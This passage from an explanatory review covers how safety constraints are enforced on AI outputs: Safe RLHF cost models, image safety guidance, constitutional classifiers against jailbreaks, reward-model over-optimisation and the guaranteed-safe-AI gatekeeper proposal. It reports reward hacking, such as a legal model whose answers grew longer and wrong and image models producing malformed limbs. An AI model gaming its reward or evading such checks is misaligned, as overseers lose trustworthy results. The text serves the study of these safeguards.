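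The system's instructions had not asked for such statements, and Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. Even a proper reference is not enough if the specification is too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, every proof refers to a named specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another.

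People write wrong specifications too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) claims that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard for quantum-resistant encryption, had computed a different function from the published standard since 2024. If so, a complete proof against that specification would have guaranteed the wrong function. The two companies are in a dispute, and this is Symbolic Software's account.

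A specification can also leave something out. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of a test of a verified file-compression program in which automated attacks exposed only two bugs. One was a way to make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the underlying C++ runtime, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

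## Enforcing rules that need a learned judge

A program can check whether a reply is valid JSON, but not whether it is honest or would help someone cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains why such rules are hard to define exactly. How much harm advice does can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Enforcing a rule against advice that the system itself "believes" to be harmful would require reading beliefs out of a neural network, which nobody can do reliably.

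Developers therefore train a network, called a *learned judge*, to score outputs, and use its score in place of the constraint function. Most of the methods for physical constraints have a counterpart that uses this score, but these counterparts enforce the score rather than the rule itself.

### Penalties and multipliers in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split those preferences in two. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and they compared pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harm. A *reward model* learned the helpfulness comparisons and a *cost model* learned the harm comparisons. If two answers have costs C₁ and C₂, the predicted probability that a person finds the first more harmful is

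1 / (1 + exp(C₂ − C₁))

Training also pushes the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The condition C ≤ 0 then works like the minimum distance between two atoms, but its boundary is only an estimate. Over three rounds of training, the cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels for 85% to 96% of test answers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 67% of the time.

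Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to satisfy C ≤ 0, but found this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The language model's weights θ and a multiplier λ pull in opposite directions on one objective:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of −J_R + λJ_C

J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost plus a safety margin. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates the multiplier by

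ln λ_new = ln λ + αλJ_C

If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 2, the multiplier rises to 1.22. If J_C is −2, it falls to 0.82, and training can put more weight on helpfulness again. Similarly, the multiplier in Lagrangian dual flows grows as long as a physical violation lasts.

Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, reduced the share of answers that people labelled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The adjustable multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of the seven fixed penalty weights tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 100.

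Like a physics penalty, a limit on the average cost can hide rare failures, and safe answers with negative costs can even offset a very harmful one. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which would meet a limit of zero. Later methods address this in different ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a limit that holds with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

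The optimisation can also fail to reach its target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes it as an open question whether multiplier methods can guarantee that the final model converges. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) uses multipliers to repair a language model's safety after someone has modified its internal activations. It reports that the constraints held closely in practice but were not guaranteed to hold exactly.

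### Safety guidance and concept removal in image models

Image models can use the same kind of guidance that Hao and colleagues used against implausible motion. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced it for safety. The developer describes unwanted content in a short text, which lists about 20 concepts such as violence and nudity, and each sampling step pushes the image away from that description. *Detect-and-Guide* (2025) writes this kind of update as

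ε̂ = (1 − s) ε₀ + s (ε_p − Mε_u)

Here ε₀, ε_p and ε_u are the noise predictions with no text, with the user's prompt and with the unsafe description. The guidance strength is s, and M sets the size of the correction at each pixel, so harmless parts of the image can stay unchanged.

A strong correction at high noise can change the whole composition, so Safe Latent Diffusion starts correcting only after some warm-up steps. It also builds up momentum, which helps remove large unwanted features that formed during those steps. Its strongest setting reduced the measured rate of inappropriate images to zero.

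Such rates depend on other learned judges. *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) describes a common test with 4,703 prompts in seven categories. The test counts an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flags it, so a score of zero means that neither classifier flagged any image. Latent-CLIP is also a learned judge. It works directly on the compressed codes of a latent diffusion model, which avoids the decoder that a physical check would need. It came close to the results of Safe Latent Diffusion and used less computation than a judge that works on pixels.

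Safety guidance works less well when harmful and harmless meanings overlap in one image. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that existing methods often leave unsafe content in such cases or damage an acceptable image. Its own method bases each correction on the current state of the image to reduce both problems. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that its results depend on how well its safety function captures safety, which people define differently across cultures and settings.

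Concept removal changes the model's weights instead. In the method that Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, a copy of the network learns a new noise prediction for an unwanted concept c:

ε_new(xₜ, c) ≈ ε_old(xₜ) − η [ε_old(xₜ, c) − ε_old(xₜ)]

If the old network predicts 0.5 at some pixel without the concept and 0.7 with it, and η is 1, the new network learns to predict 0.3. Asking for the concept now steers the image away from it. Someone who downloads the model cannot simply switch this off, as they could with a separate guidance program. But the training covers only the descriptions the developer chose, so the model may get worse at generating related concepts, and there may still be other ways to generate the removed one.

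### Classifiers that screen outputs

Like a validity filter, a classifier can also check an answer while the model writes it or afterward. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *constitutional classifiers*, trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The classifiers screen both the user's request and the answer. They cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, but blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added about 24% to the computation.

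Small error rates still matter when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 4,000 harmless ones, and misses five harmful ones. A stricter filter would catch some of those five but block more harmless requests. A check for overlapping atoms avoids most of this trade-off because valid structures usually lie well inside the limit.

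### Why projection does not carry over

Projection needs a trustworthy boundary and a meaningful distance to it. Text has no such distance, because deleting "not" from a safety instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. A harmful request also has no obvious nearest harmless answer, because a refusal, a warning and a partial answer are all candidates.

The distance between two images can be measured, but the nearest image that satisfies a learned judge may look exactly like the original. Suppose a judge scores an image by multiplying each of its million pixel values, between 0 and 1, by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. If an image scores 1 above the limit, the nearest acceptable image differs from it by only 0.001 at every pixel. That change satisfies the judge but is invisible to a viewer, whereas pushing two overlapping atoms apart removes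 the overlap itself.

The closest counterpart is *Detect-and-Guide*'s aim of moving an unsafe image to "a nearby safe mode". It uses guidance to do this, but nothing ensures that the image gets there. Constrained discrete diffusion can project word probabilities, but with a learned judge it would have the same problem as the image example.

### Over-optimisation

Optimising against a judge makes its errors more common. For a fixed judge's score r and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model p, the best possible distribution has a known form, which Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use in their analysis:

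p_t(x) ∝ p(x) exp(t r(x))

Here t is the strength of optimisation. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are good and score 1, while 1% are bad but the judge mistakenly scores them 3. The bad answers make up 7% of the output at t = 1 and 80% at t = 3. Feynman-Kac steering targets a distribution of the same form, so stricter steering with a learned judge moves samples toward the judge's mistakes, rather than toward the constrained distribution as it would with an exact physical energy.

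*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment and training smaller judges on its verdicts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the resulting curve for the true reward as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with d = √KL

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and returns to its starting level at about 55. In the 2024 study, the curve also fit methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

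More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on the average gain in true reward for a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the rewards and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ, and ten times as many raise that limit by only 8%. Results from experiments with judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted a law of this form with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. The law implies that a developer should increase K no faster than the logarithm of M.

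The true reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly and does no harm. At the other extreme, *Better Call Reward* (2026) found an immediate decline in a language model trained on legal questions:

| Training step | KL divergence | Reward used in training | Correct answers |
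|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

These accuracies come from only 84 questions, but a larger test confirmed the decline. By the end of training, 141 of 320 answers had changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

Choi and colleagues try to forecast the curve before any optimisation. They use several human ratings of each item to estimate how closely the judge's score follows human opinion, and whether the items it rates highest are as good as that trend implies. The forecast had smaller errors than one based on the trend alone, but it covers only gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.1. In an actual training run, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gave for the same divergence.

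Diffusion models tuned on learned rewards show similar failures. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a flow-matching model late in training (step 780) added people nobody had asked for and drifted towards an animated style. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image model on a score for including the requested objects, and the images lost their backgrounds. Adding a score for visual quality helped. A KL penalty mainly slowed the process, and runs with and without it showed similar faults at equal reward. The 2022 study of language models likewise found that a KL penalty did not improve the true reward available at a given divergence.

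Learned judges can also reward physically impossible images. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, on several rewards. Training on an object detector's score raised that score but lowered visual quality, and training on a human-preference score did roughly the reverse. Every reward led to images with faults such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets.

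Hong and colleagues tested eight existing judges on 202 pairs of images, each with one intact and one malformed image. The judges picked the intact image 39% to 68% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. A judge built to detect such faults from about 200 example images reached 80%. Adding this judge to training alongside the human-preference score raised realism on a benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

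Users may also deliberately search for a judge's errors, so a filter's error rate on ordinary requests can underestimate how often it fails in use.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to replace trust in tests and learned scores with quantitative guarantees. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
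- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system's output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The AI system can remain a black box. It submits a plan, and a *gatekeeper* program lets the plan take effect only if the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by rigour. World models range from learned simulators to models derived from the laws of physics, and verifiers range from informal tests to complete proofs. Specifications can include learned components for concepts that are hard to define, which would bring back some of the problems of a learned judge.

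The guarantee weakens if the world model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001 per step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Objections and replies

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees, but says the proofs concern the effects of an output, not the network that produced it. The physical cases support this distinction. For example, PoseBusters can check a molecule from any generator without any information about how the generator works.

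The world model is a harder problem, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal only moves the difficulty into that model. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified properties of its software, but one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission to software. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that a catastrophic policy can pass the verifier if the world model is wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can certify that a model matches an open-ended world, because any formal description of that world is another model.

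Ammann answers that a model can be cautious without being precise. It might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and a monitor could switch to a safer backup system if measurements contradict the model. A cautious model would have helped the robot on the wet floor, because a planner that assumed weak brakes would have rejected the plan. But this requires knowing a safe limit for the brakes, and nobody knows a comparable limit for how people will react to a persuasive text.

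Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new DNA sequence is dangerous, a program would have to simulate a human body, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Omohundro, who helped write the original proposal, replies in a comment on Ammann's essay that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that is not on an approved list. Like measuring the distance between two atoms, that check is exact and takes little computation. Ammann suggests a broader test of whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter human cells. He accepts that this is beyond current abilities and would exclude some useful gene therapies. Such a test would not yet be exact, because co-folding models still place molecules in binding sites that should no longer hold them.

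Ammann concedes that safety can't be formally defined for chatbots because natural language is too open. The proposal suits areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replies in the comments that supporters exclude language when they discuss the proposal's feasibility, yet call for rigorous guarantees for current AI when they argue for its importance.

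Another objection is that people would bypass the system. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a short loop of code turns an AI tool that only answers questions into an agent that acts. Omohundro's answer is to place gatekeepers in front of the equipment, so that any agent has to supply a proof. As with a filter for finished samples, this works only if every output passes through the check. ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on the proposal. In its May 2026 programme document, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on verification tools, starting with cybersecurity.

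The change also reflects faster progress in AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models will probably learn the necessary mathematics without a dedicated project, so £18 million was freed for the tools. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries support that expectation. Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

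*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also presents a limit in principle, a theorem that no gatekeeper for AI agents can certify every safe program using a finite set of rules. A cautious gatekeeper can still keep out unsafe programs by rejecting everything it cannot certify, but it will then also reject some safe ones.

Validity was enforceable in the physical cases when the check was cheap, exact and complete enough for the purpose. The same three tests separate the proposal's promising uses from the rest:

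| Check | Cheap to run | Exact | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between atoms | yes | yes | overlaps, but not whether a drug is in the right place |
| Crystal stability from a learned potential | fairly | no | energy, but not whether anyone can make the crystal |
| DNA order against an approved list | yes | yes | every order, but it blocks useful sequences not on the list |
| Proof that software cannot crash | yes, once written | yes, if the model of the computer is right | crashes, but not wrong results |
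| Learned judge of harmful advice | yes | no | in principle, any kind of harm |

### The case for trained judgement

The last row also shows the main advantage of learned judges, which is that they may handle cases no rule mentions. A written rule covers only what its author foresaw. A rule against discussing poisons would block a parent's question about which garden plants are dangerous to a toddler, and it would miss a harmful request that never names a poison. A model trained on many examples can take purpose and context into account. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) builds on this idea by having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of broad principles, then training it on the results.

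Safe RLHF provides some evidence that such training generalises, since its evaluation used prompts that were not in the training data. But the prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm, so the result is little evidence about new kinds of harm. Kang and colleagues' video models looked competent within their training range and failed outside it, and a developer cannot easily tell in advance where trained judgement will also fail. Ammann similarly criticises Constitutional AI because people can read its principles but cannot tell exactly how these will affect the model's behaviour.

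Some co-folding models already combine learned behaviour with exact checks. The network learns molecular geometry from data, and a simple program corrects the clashes. A laboratory could divide the work the same way, checking every DNA order against an approved list and relying on the AI system's trained judgement for advice about the experiment.
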